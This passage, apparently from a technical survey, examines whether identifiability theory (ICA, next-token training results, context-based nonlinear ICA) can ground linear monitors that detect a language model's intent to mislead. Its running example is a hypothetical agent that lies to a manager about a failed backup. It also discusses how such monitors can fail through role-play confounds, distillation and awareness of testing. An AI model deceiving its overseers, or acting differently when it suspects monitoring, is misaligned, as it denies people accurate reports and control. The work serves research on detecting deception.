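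Locatello and colleagues also tested how well inductive biases work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images for which the true factors, such as shape and position, are known. They used six methods, all autoencoders with an extra term meant to encourage disentangled codes. On each data set, they ran each method at six strengths of this term, with 50 random seeds per strength. They then scored how cleanly each model had separated the factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

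Some runs did separate the factors well, so the biases were of some use, but reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels were poor guides to which runs those were. Settings that had worked on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another in only 59.3% of trials, even with the same scoring method. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues report that they found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision. They mention a proposed stability heuristic that favours runs whose representations resemble those from other random seeds, but runs that agree may all have learned the same mixture of the factors.

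These were small networks and toy images from 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large language model, whose training may favour the right solution much more strongly. The selection problem doesn't depend on size, though. A developer who trusts a feature because training "naturally" finds the true variables needs evidence for that beyond the fit.

### Linear ICA on language model activations

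Activations are sums of vectors added by successive layers, so a linear mixture is at least a plausible model of them. Barez and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that classical ICA suits them. It assumes as many sources as dimensions, but researchers expect activations to contain more features than dimensions, and those features may not be independent. Early studies found ICA's results no more interpretable than those of SAEs.

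Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that unsuitable software was partly to blame. They collected a million activations per layer from each of three small open models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They scaled every activation to length one, whitened the data and searched for the rotation with the most non-Gaussian outputs. On unscaled GPT-2 activations, the search met the usual stopping rule in only 2 of 12 layers. With scaled activations and a looser rule that tolerates a few unsettled components, it met the rule in 10.

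They then drew 50 random components from each model, leaving out any that had not settled, and annotators tried to describe what activated each one. The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 by writing prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that should not, and found 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "Gaming language" scored 16.4 on a sentence about a tank that fails to "kite" and healers who get overwhelmed, but −0.3 on a sentence of the same form about a manager who fails to delegate.

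About four in five randomly chosen components had a description that passed a second check. This is strong evidence that linear ICA finds readable directions, since a random rotation of the space would be unlikely to do as well. It is much weaker evidence that these directions are the true sources, because a blend of sources can be readable too. A component for "conversations in which somebody lies" would pass the same check, even though it does not distinguish a lying character from a lying model. Liu and Han treat the labels as working hypotheses. One Gemma component is labeled "Accusation of bad behavior", which describes the text rather than the model's intentions.

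Liu and Han's comparison with SAEs is also evidence against treating the components as the only correct set. For each component, they looked for the closest direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most matches were moderate, and many components had no close counterpart. If both methods had recovered the same sources, the SAE should contain a near copy of every component.

The theorem behind linear ICA probably doesn't apply here. Dividing each activation by its length is nonlinear. Even if x = As held beforehand, the rescaled sources would all share the divisor ‖x‖ and would generally no longer be independent. Whitening also forces the outputs to be uncorrelated, so linear ICA cannot return both intent to mislead and role-play if the two are correlated in the developer's data, which seems likely.

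Intent may also be hard to find with a method that relies on non-Gaussianity. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs before it activates, and found that the most heavy-tailed components tended to need the least (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Many of these respond to single words or short phrases. Intent to mislead presumably depends on a lot of context, including what the model has read and what the user already knows. If it follows the same pattern, activations along its direction will be closer to Gaussian than those for the word "after", which will make the direction harder for linear ICA to identify.

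## What next-token training fixes about a model's representations

The impossibility results allow the mixing function to be any smooth invertible map. A trained language model's last layer is more constrained, because one fixed rule converts its activations into next-token probabilities. As a result, if two models make the same predictions, their last-layer activations cannot be nonlinear transformations of each other.

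### Equal predictions, linearly related activations

Let t be the text so far and e(t) the last-layer activation at its final token, a vector with d entries. The model also stores a vector v(y) of the same length for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | t) = exp(e(t)·v(y)) / Z(t)

where Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting the same expression for a reference token y₀ removes Z:

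log p(y | t) − log p(y₀ | t) = e(t)·(v(y) − v(y₀)).

Suppose that a second model, with activations e′(t) of the same length and token vectors v′(y), gives every token the same probability after every text. Then the right-hand sides must agree too. Choose d tokens, make the differences v(y) − v(y₀) the columns of a matrix V, and build V′ in the same way. This gives Vᵀe(t) = V′ᵀe′(t), and if V is invertible,

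e(t) = M e′(t), with M = (Vᵀ)⁻¹V′ᵀ.

The matrix M is the same for every text. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to earlier work by Roeder, Metz and Kingma and by Khemakhem and colleagues.

The proof needs a diversity condition, which requires both the token differences and the activations to span all d dimensions. Spanning token differences guarantee an invertible V, and spanning activations then guarantee that M is invertible. The condition is plausible for language models because they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and only a thousand or so representation dimensions (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*).

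The theorem doesn't assume independence, so intent and role-play can be correlated to any degree. It also doesn't limit the complexity of the layers below. Two models with identical predictions still cannot differ by something like the three-step remix.

The representations of two models that make the same predictions can still differ by any invertible matrix. Replacing e(t) with Me(t) and v(y) with (Mᵀ)⁻¹v(y) changes no inner product, and therefore no prediction. The predictions therefore don't determine lengths or angles, and two directions that are perpendicular in one model may be nearly parallel in another. The theorem also relates the models only to each other, not to any true latent variables.

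Marconato and colleagues prove that if diversity fails, the linear relation holds only for the parts of the activations that affect the inner products, and the rest can vary in any way. A monitor might therefore find a signal of deception in one model that is missing from another model with exactly the same behaviour.

### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers have found many linear patterns in language models. Marconato and colleagues asked which of these every model with the same predictions must share. One of their cases is close to what a deception probe does. Take a text t and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model can be linearly probed for q if some vector w and number k satisfy

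log [p(yes | t, q) / p(no | t, q)] = w·e(t) + k

for every text t. The left-hand side comes from running the model on the text followed by the question, while the right-hand side uses only the activation from before the question.

If this holds in one model, it holds in every equivalent model that meets the diversity condition. Substituting e(t) = M e′(t) turns w·e(t) into (Mᵀw)·e′(t), and the models give the same answer probabilities by assumption. The same argument works in reverse, so either all the equivalent models have the property or none do. This also applies to the question "Is the speaker trying to mislead?", but the theorem does not establish whether the models have the property for that question.

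In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested the property on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They found that tense and truthfulness were largely linear, while language and subjectivity were less consistently so. For tense, the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's answers was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, where 0 is a perfect match.

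Such a probe learns to predict the model's answer, whether or not it is right. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, yet a linear probe on its middle layers could approximately recover its wrong answers. A model that always gives the same answer passes trivially, with w = 0. Valer and colleagues compute a separate score to catch such cases. This matters for deception because a model may well answer "No" every time someone asks whether it is misleading them.

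### Concepts as log-probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect activations to the latent variables that produced the text. In their model, a list of concepts c, each with finitely many values, generates both the text so far and the next token. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. Some may leave no visible mark on a sentence, and the paper's examples of these include a speaker's intent. Once the concepts are given, the next token no longer depends on the earlier text, so

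p(y | t) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | t), summed over all combinations c.

A perfectly trained network reproduces these probabilities. Liu and colleagues set them equal to the inner-product formula, take logarithms and subtract a reference token, as before. They conclude that

e(t) ≈ A·[log p(c | t)] + b

where the bracket is a list with one entry for every combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. In other words, the activation is roughly a linear function of how probable the text makes each combination.

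Besides diversity, the approximation needs three conditions:

- The text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts. The probability ε left over for all but the likeliest combination must be close to 0.
- Swapping one of the tokens used to build V for the reference token hardly changes p(c | y). The change must be small compared with 1/|log ε|.
- The same swap changes log p(c | t, y) by at most δ, and δ must also be close to 0.

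The last condition is stronger than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the change in log p(c | t, y) equals

log [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y | t) / p(y₀ | t)].

If this is at most δ for every combination and every text, the log ratio between the two tokens can differ by at most 2δ from one text to another. Those log ratios determine e(t), so as δ goes to 0 the activation stops depending on the text. Liu and colleagues say the condition covers only the combinations relevant to a given text. That makes the problem less severe but leaves unclear when the theorem applies. The support for the approximation is therefore mostly experimental.

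In simulations with binary latent variables generated from random causal graphs, a small network was trained to predict each observed variable from the others. With three latent variables, linear classifiers recovered the latent variables more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts. The pattern held for four to eight latent variables and for sparser and denser graphs.

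The experiments on real models used 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts", or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, the researchers computed the average difference between the activations of the paired words, and separately trained a linear classifier to distinguish the first words from the second. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference vector for its own concept and hardly at all with the other 26. The match held when the difference vectors and classifiers were computed from separate halves of the data. Shuffled labels provided a chance baseline.

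This is good evidence that the 27 concepts have separate directions, but weaker evidence for the log-probability formula, because any representation with one direction per concept would pass the same test. The low overlap between different concepts is unsurprising, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Liu and colleagues later saw the same pattern in eight more sets of pairs, including words for truth and falsity such as "authentic" and "fake", though none of these examples involves anyone lying.

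Their check of the conditions is less convincing. They combined the 27 classifiers' outputs into a rough stand-in for p(c | t) and used it to estimate ε. Only 5% of the estimates were below 0.747, although the theorem needs a value near 0. They are reassured that the error term, the change in p(c | y) multiplied by |log ε|, was at most 0.086. But |log ε| is small because ε is so far from 0. With ε = 0.01 and the same changes in p(c | y), the largest error term would be about 1.35.

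### A readout for intent

Suppose the approximation does hold, and that intent to mislead and fiction are two of the concepts, each either present or absent. If they are also independent given the text, the formula simplifies to

e(t) ≈ ℓ₁(t)·a₁ + ℓ₂(t)·a₂ + b

where ℓ₁ is the log-odds of intent given the text, ℓ₂ is the log-odds of fiction, and a₁ and a₂ are fixed directions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a similar formula, in which activations approximate a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts.

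If a₁ and a₂ are not parallel, some vector w satisfies w·a₁ = 1 and w·a₂ = 0. The score w·e(t) then equals ℓ₁(t) plus a constant, so a linear readout of intent exists. With more concepts, such a readout requires that a₁ not be a linear combination of the other directions, a condition that is harder to meet when there are more concepts than dimensions.

This is affine recovery of the log-odds. If a₁ = (2, 1) and a₂ = (1, −1), the activation has the same form as in the earlier example, where adding the two coordinates isolated intent. A monitor that instead takes the inner product with a₁, the direction in which intent moves the activation, gets 5ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ plus a constant, so its score also depends on fiction. Both scores are linear, and next-token training does not determine which one measures intent. The developer needs labels or other evidence about intent to identify w.

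The direction a₁ could also be zero. In the formula, it depends on how much each next token, taken alone, raises or lowers the probability of intent. When the manager asks about the backup, "Yes" is a lie if the backup failed and the truth if it worked, so without the facts, seeing "Yes" may not change the probability of intent. If this were true of every token, e(t) would not encode intent under these assumptions, even though intent and the facts together determine the answer.

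### Intent in the text and intent in the model

The quantity ℓ₁ measures how strongly a text suggests that its speaker means to mislead. The concepts in the theory are variables behind the training text, such as what an author or a character wanted. The model's own intent is not among them, because it did not help produce that text. When the manager pastes in the story about a lying technician, ℓ₁ should be high even though the model answers honestly. When the agent misleads the manager on its own initiative with "It started at two, right on schedule", the text may contain little sign of deception, so ℓ₁ could be low.

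A model's representation of a character's deception might still overlap with its representation of its own. Tracking whether the technician Sam is lying helps a model predict what Sam says next, and a model playing Sam may use the same representation to produce the lie. If so, a readout of the character's intent would catch this kind of deception. It would also flag deceptive lines that an actor merely recites, as the probes tested by Gupta and colleagues did. Experiments would have to show whether a model reuses the representation when it deceives without playing a role, since the identifiability theorems don't address this.

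A probe can read out a feature that the model does not rely on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test for this by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed. At the last layer of a model that meets the diversity condition, every direction affects the probability of some token, so removing one will almost certainly change the model's output in some way. The useful test for deception is therefore whether removing the direction changes the misleading answer.

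These theorems also cover only the last layer, while monitors tend to read earlier ones. Later layers can undo a transformation of an earlier layer, so equal outputs constrain intermediate layers much less. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against using last-layer results to justify claims about intermediate layers. It reports a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Nielsen and colleagues call identifiability for intermediate layers an open problem.

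### Models that match only approximately

No two training runs produce exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, the average extra log-loss from using one model's probabilities in place of the other's. Next-token training minimises the KL divergence between the training text's distribution and the model's, plus a constant. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to 0 even when no linear map brings their activations close together.

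Two models can have a small KL divergence without having linearly related activations, because the divergence barely changes when they disagree about unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the divergence grows by less than 0.00001. But the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, and the linear relation between the models' activations depends on log-probabilities. In one constructed pair of models, lengthening the token vectors reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of activations, after the best linear alignment, stayed at or below 0.001.

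In ordinary training, too, two runs of a small image classifier reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their two-dimensional representations was only 0.55. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so those of large language models may differ less between runs. Nelson and colleagues found that the representations of the two Pythia-160M copies they compared aligned fairly well.

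A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a different measure does give a guarantee. It compares the centred inner products e(t)·v(y) directly, so unlikely tokens get full weight. If this distance is small enough, the two models' activations are close to linearly related, and a concept that a linear probe can read in one model remains readable in the other. A small KL divergence guarantees a small distance only if it is still small after being multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability either model gives to any token. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

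They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds, and tested whether linear probes could still read attributes such as crest colour.

| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Probe accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained on the new distance (two versions) | 0.92 | 0.72 and 0.75 |

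Guessing would score about 0.03 on the attributes, so the student trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's performance but lost nearly all of the linear structure. These were ten-dimensional representations of images, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. Still, a developer who distils a monitored model into a cheaper one has good reason to test the deception probe again, even if the new model does as well on every benchmark. Refitting the probe may not help, because deception may no longer be linearly readable from the new model's activations.

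### After reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after next-token training, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. The linear relation between models with equal predictions still holds after this training, because its proof uses only the output formula, not how the model learned its probabilities. But there is less reason to expect equal predictions. Next-token training moves every run towards the same target, the distribution of the training text. In reinforcement learning, many ways of answering can receive the same reward, so two runs may end up with different distributions. A penalty for moving away from the original model can make the target unique again, but the target then depends on the reward as well as the text.

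Reinforcement learning weakens the log-probability formula more, because the formula's derivation equates the model's predictions with those of the process that generated the text. After reinforcement learning the two differ, and the more the reward changes the model's answers, the less we can infer from the formula about the new activations. This complicates deception monitoring, since one way a model might learn to mislead is through training in which misleading answers can earn reward.

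The linear patterns don't seem to vanish with further training. Valer and colleagues found theirs in instruction-tuned models, and Liu and colleagues found separate directions for word pairs in the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models. Neither group compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether a readout for intent keeps its direction.

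## Recovery from changes in context

The theorems about next-token training relate models to one another, but they don't determine which direction represents which latent variable. A developer can learn more by collecting activations in several known contexts. Suppose a model misleads people more often when they can't check its answers, and plays roles more often when the prompt asks for a story. Coordinates that mix intent to mislead with role-play may be independent in one context, but usually not in all of them, so each additional context can rule out some wrong solutions.

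Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, developed this idea into a general theory. They call the context u an auxiliary variable. It can be a time, a class label or an experimental condition, as long as the developer observes it along with x. They assume that

log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u).

The latent variables are independent once the context is known, although the context can change the distribution of each. They don't have to be independent overall. If one instruction makes both intent and role-play more common, the two will be correlated in the pooled data, which the theory allows provided the correlation disappears within each context. The mixing function f must be the same in every context.

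### Subtracting a reference context

The proof is easiest to follow for the family of distributions in Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. In the simplest case, each latent variable has the density

p(sᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(sᵢ)·exp(λᵢ(u)·Tᵢ(sᵢ)) / Zᵢ(u).

Here Qᵢ is a baseline shape that all contexts share, Tᵢ is the aspect of the variable that changes, λᵢ(u) is a number that controls the change, and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. A normal variable with mean zero and variance σ² fits this form with T(s) = s² and λ = −1/(2σ²).

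To get the density of an activation x, write s = f⁻¹(x) and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹, called the Jacobian. Its determinant accounts for the way f⁻¹ stretches or compresses space. Then

log p(x | u) = log |det J(x)| + Σᵢ [log Qᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(u)·Tᵢ(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u)].

The Jacobian is the difficult part, because f is unknown and can be arbitrarily complicated. But it doesn't depend on u, and neither does Qᵢ. Subtracting the same expression for a reference context u₀ removes both:

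log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)]·Tᵢ(sᵢ) + a constant.

The left-hand side depends only on the data, so with unlimited samples a developer could estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two contexts apart. The right-hand side is linear in the values Tᵢ(sᵢ), no matter how nonlinear f is.

With n latent variables, take n contexts besides the reference one and put the differences λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀) into a matrix L, with one row per context. Now suppose that a rival model with latent variables ŝ gives the same distribution of x in every context. Its log ratios must be the same, so

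L·T(s) = L̃·T̃(ŝ) + b,

where the tildes mark the rival's versions and b is a constant vector. If L is invertible,

T(s) = A·T̃(ŝ) + c, with A = L⁻¹L̃.

The same method worked for next-token prediction, where subtracting a reference token removed the term Z. But here s can be the true latent variables, so any model that fits all the contexts must recover the values Tᵢ(sᵢ) up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

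### Two latent variables and three contexts

The proof requires L to be invertible, which is a stronger condition than having enough contexts. Let s₁ be intent to mislead and s₂ be role-play. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero, and the contexts change only their variances. The developer compares two contexts with a reference context in which both variances are 1/6, so both λ values there are −3.

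| Design | Context | Variance of intent | Variance of role-play | Row of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | (1, 1) |
| Joint | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (2, 2) |
| Separate | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | (1, 0) |
| Separate | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | (1, 1) |

In the joint design, the two log ratios are s₁² + s₂² and 2(s₁² + s₂²), apart from constants. Both depend only on the sum, so the developer can't tell how it splits between intent and role-play. Rotating every point (s₁, s₂) around the origin by an angle that changes smoothly with its distance from the origin leaves the distribution unchanged in all three contexts. The data therefore still allow nonlinear mixtures of intent and role-play, and more data from these contexts would not help.

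In the separate design, the log ratios are s₁² and s₁² + s₂². Subtracting the first from the second gives s₂², so a monitor can recover both directions from the contexts.

Khemakhem and colleagues point out that L is almost surely invertible if the λ values are random and independent. But an invertible matrix can still be useless in practice. If the rows are (1, 1) and (2, 2.01), the developer has to find s₂² by subtracting twice the first log ratio from the second and dividing by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the second log ratio becomes an error of 1 in s₂². Developers also choose the contexts for deception rather than sampling them at random, and may easily choose several that change the same things in the same proportions.

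### Removing the linear map

The developer doesn't observe L, so the matrix A remains unknown. In the separate design it might seem that A could still blend the variables, for example as

s₁² = a·ŝ₁² + b·ŝ₂² + c.

The left-hand side is never negative, so a and b can't be negative either. It reaches zero, so c must be 0. If a and b were both positive, the right-hand side would be zero only at the point ŝ = (0, 0). But s₁ is zero along a line of points, one for each value of s₂. So either a or b is zero, and s₁ is a rescaled copy of a single recovered variable.

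Under mild smoothness conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues prove the same for any T that neither always rises nor always falls. They also prove elementwise recovery when at least two aspects of each variable change, such as its mean and variance, but this requires more contexts (2n + 1 for two aspects).

Hyvärinen and colleagues reach elementwise recovery without assuming this family of distributions. They need 2n + 1 contexts in which the slopes and curvatures of the log densities change in 2n linearly independent ways. They call this their only main assumption that isn't weak or natural. If the changes are too simple to satisfy it, their theory guarantees recovery only up to a linear map, which they suggest removing with linear ICA.

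Linear ICA can't separate the latent variables if they are normally distributed and only their means change. Suppose intent (s₁) and role-play (s₂) are independent with variance one in every context, and their means in three contexts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The rotated variables (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent with variance one in every context. Their means are (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0), and they fit the data as well as the originals do. This is a realistic worry for deception, since a context may only make a model somewhat more inclined to mislead. The developer would then recover the variables only up to an affine transformation, and would need labels to isolate intent.

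### Estimating the variables

To estimate the latent variables, Hyvärinen and colleagues train a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled contexts. The network must compute its score as a sum of terms, each combining the context with a single feature of x. With unlimited data and sufficiently varied contexts, each feature becomes a one-variable transformation of a different latent variable.

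Khemakhem and colleagues instead fit the whole distribution of the data in each context, using a variational autoencoder (a neural network that models how latent variables generate observations). In one simulation, they used a neural network to mix five latent variables, with 1,000 samples in each of 40 contexts. The recovered variables had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three autoencoders that ignored the context did not recover them.

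In another simulation, they made the contexts differ so much in one coordinate that this coordinate alone was enough to tell them apart. An older method, which trains a network to predict the context from x, reached high accuracy without separating the latent variables. Fitting the whole distribution avoided this failure. The same failure could affect deception monitoring, because a network could learn to distinguish "monitored" from "unmonitored" conversations just by detecting the sentence about monitoring.

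The theorems also idealise activations. They assume continuous latent variables, so they don't cover an intent that is simply present or absent. They require that different values of s always give different activations, which is hard to satisfy if a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. They also treat activations as continuous, which is probably one of the milder approximations. Activations are strictly discrete, because only finitely many texts of a given length exist. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim for discrete observations after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible there too.

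### Candidate contexts for deception

To apply the theory to the agent with the failed backup, a developer could vary at least five things. The last column gives judgements, not experimental results.

| Context | Example | What probably changes along with intent |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The manager has or hasn't seen the log | The model's estimate of what the manager knows |
| Incentive | The operator does or doesn't reward a clean record | The stakes, and suspicion of a test if the reward is conspicuous |
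| Oversight | The prompt says that someone will or won't review the conversation | Awareness of testing |
| Instruction | The operator asks for honesty or for a cover-up | Role-play and obedience |
| Training checkpoint | Two snapshots of the model answer the same question | General ability and awareness of testing, but not the prompt's topic or role |

The theorems allow every variable to change between contexts, provided that the contexts change them in enough different combinations. Audience looks like the best candidate for a prompt to vary, because the topic, the role and the question can all stay the same. In Shkolnikov's trading experiment, what the manager knew affected the models' preference for denial. Varying oversight is riskier. Telling the model about monitoring more emphatically might double the changes in both intent and awareness of testing that a plain statement causes,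 which would reproduce the joint design. The same could happen with a hint, a request and an order to deceive.

Crossing the contexts helps less than one would expect from the number of combinations. Two audiences, two incentives and two levels of oversight make eight contexts, but if their effects on λ add up, every row of L is a sum of the same three effects, so L has rank three at most. That is too low a rank for even four latent variables, such as intent, topic, role-play and awareness of testing, for which the theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues would require nine contexts.

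Independence within each context is harder to defend. A model may have more reason to mislead when the failure is worse, and less when it suspects a test. The developer can remove the dependence on the failure by using one kind of failure per context. But the model's suspicion is unobserved and can vary between conversations even when the prompt's remarks about oversight are identical.

Conditioning on some contexts makes independent features dependent. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against choosing a context variable u that is a function of the observed data x. Suppose that intent and role-play are independent and each is present in half of all conversations, and that a language-model judge flags every answer showing either of them. All the flagged answers without intent then involve role-play, but only half of those with intent do. A developer who used the judge's verdict as the context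 would break the independence assumption by sorting the data this way.

The mixing function f is at least partly fixed when the same model is used in every context, because the weights don't change. But f also includes how intent is expressed in the text, which may vary between contexts. For example, a model might write stage directions when it follows an order to deceive, but stay vague when it misleads on its own initiative. If separate mechanisms produce these two kinds of deception, the contexts may also change different latent variables.

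The prompt's wording causes a further problem, because a sentence such as "Nobody will read this conversation" leaves a trace in the activations throughout one context but not the other. If this trace separates the contexts completely, no activation could occur in both. The log ratio in the proof is then infinite, and a monitor can learn nothing about intent by comparing the contexts. Paraphrasing the sentence might make the trace less distinct, but the sentence's meaning would remain.

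Training checkpoints avoid this problem because the prompts can be identical. But training changes the weights and therefore f, so the Jacobians of the two checkpoints no longer cancel, which leaves an unknown function of x in the equation. The developer could instead feed the transcripts from both checkpoints to one fixed model and record its activations. This would restore a common mixing function, but the activations would show how the fixed model represents the text, not what happened inside the model that wrote it.

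### Earlier tokens as context

Earlier activations in a conversation can also serve as context, because they carry information about later ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the past of a time series can serve as u. For example, intent to mislead might persist over a whole answer, while the grammatical number of a noun lasts for a word or two. A blend of the two would have a mixed pattern of persistence. An earlier theorem required every source to have a different pattern, which Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. The requirement could fail here, because role-play may well last as long as intent to mislead. Later results also separate variables with identical patterns, if their dependence on the past is sufficiently non-Gaussian.

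These methods still assume that the variables are independent once the past is known. A single new message can violate this assumption. If the user writes "this was only a drill", the model's awareness of testing and its intent may both change at the same token.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, allow for such links in a method designed for language models. They assume that the activation at token t is a linear mixture xₜ = A·sₜ, where

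sₜ = M·sₜ + B₁·sₜ₋₁ + … + B_L·sₜ₋L + εₜ.

The matrix M describes how latent variables influence one another at the same token, and the matrices B describe influences from earlier tokens. The vector εₜ contains whatever is new at token t, and its entries are independent.

In a September 2025 version of the paper, Song and colleagues derived elementwise recovery from an existing theorem for nonlinear models. That theorem requires the past to change the latent variables in sufficiently varied ways. In the NeurIPS 2025 conference version, they explain that their linear model can't satisfy this requirement. The proof needs a matrix whose rank is n plus the number of same-token links, but in the linear model the rank is never more than n, so the proof fails if there is even one such link.

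Song and colleagues' replacement theorem recovers the new contributions εₜ up to order and sign if at most one is Gaussian, but it recovers the latent variables sₜ only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix. Because the model already assumed a linear mixture, this leaves the choice of coordinates for sₜ completely open. They then add a condition on M that is supposed to give elementwise recovery. Each latent variable must either influence no other at the same token or influence at least one that no other variable influences, and the fitted M must be sparse, meaning it contains few links.

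This last step seems to fail. Suppose that the stakes s₁ raise intent s₂ by m·s₁ at the same token, which satisfies the condition. We can then replace intent with s₂ − m·s₁, the part of intent that the stakes don't explain. If we also adjust A and the matrices B, the new model fits the data equally well and has no same-token links. Choosing the sparsest M would therefore favour this model over the true one. In practice, Song and colleagues also penalise links to earlier tokens, which may favour the original variables, but the stated condition doesn't guarantee that.

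The experiments moderately support using the method to find patterns over time. On synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples, its variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. A nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. Song and colleagues then trained their model on activations of Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens, looking back at most 20 tokens. In legal texts, it linked a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed". The strongest link in such texts was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all the links, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because its training pushes most links towards zero, which makes the rest stand out. On standard SAE benchmarks, it scored about as well as ordinary SAEs.

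The evidence for unique recovery is weaker. The synthetic data was designed to satisfy the assumptions. The main examples from Pythia use 3,072 features for activations with 768 dimensions, although the theorem allows no more latent variables than dimensions. Those features concern court rulings, nationalities, dates and code, so it is unclear whether the method could find something like intent, which may depend on a message hundreds of tokens earlier.

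### How much data recovery takes

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a formula for the number of samples needed:

n ≈ C·(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

In this formula, d is the number of latent variables, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant. The error ε is one minus the average correlation between the recovered and true variables. Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the latent distributions of any two contexts, so it measures how much the two most similar contexts differ. The amount of data required quadruples when ε is halved and doubles when Δ is halved. Based on simulations, Jiang suggests about 500·d/Δ samples for an error of 0.10, which would be five million samples for 100 latent variables and a divergence of 0.01.

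These numbers are unreliable because the formula depends on the contexts only through Δ, which compares them in pairs. In the joint design above, every pair of contexts differs, so Δ is positive and the formula gives a finite sample size, even though no amount of data can separate intent from role-play.

Jiang's experiments also fit the formula poorly. For ten latent variables and Δ = 1, the rule gives a recommended sample size of 5,000. Another experiment in the same paper used exactly these settings and had errors between 0.53 and 0.65, which mostly grew with longer training. In Jiang's later tests, the error fell as the data grew in only one of nine training set-ups, where doubling the data would reduce it by about 0.1%. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect optimisation. Consistent with this, the error fell from 0.576 with 500 samples to 0.513 with 10,000 when training started close to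 the true solution. However, the formula predicts a fall to about 0.13, and a developer wouldn't know the true solution and so couldn't choose to start near it.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, offer a more encouraging result for linear mixtures. They prove that the number of contexts needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables. These variables can influence one another, and each context is an intervention that may change several of them at once, without the researcher knowing which. For 1,000 variables, the base-two logarithm is about 10, whereas the theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires 2,001 contexts. However, constants in the bound could push the required number well above 10. The result includes guarantees for finite samples but doesn't cover nonlinear mixing.

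### Finding intent among the recovered variables

Even perfect elementwise recovery doesn't show which recovered variable is which. With four latent variables, any of the four outputs could be intent, and each could increase or decrease with intent, so there are eight candidates. An output that changes when the manager has seen the log is a better candidate for intent than one that doesn't. But the model's estimate of what the manager knows would also change, perhaps more strongly.

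Choosing among the eight remaining candidates requires labelled cases or behavioural tests that distinguish them. If the labelled cases include only lies to uninformed managers and honest answers to informed ones, both intent to deceive and the model's estimate of the manager's knowledge would fit the data. Adding honest answers to uninformed managers would distinguish the two, provided the developer can establish that those answers were honest.

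## Recovery from sparsity

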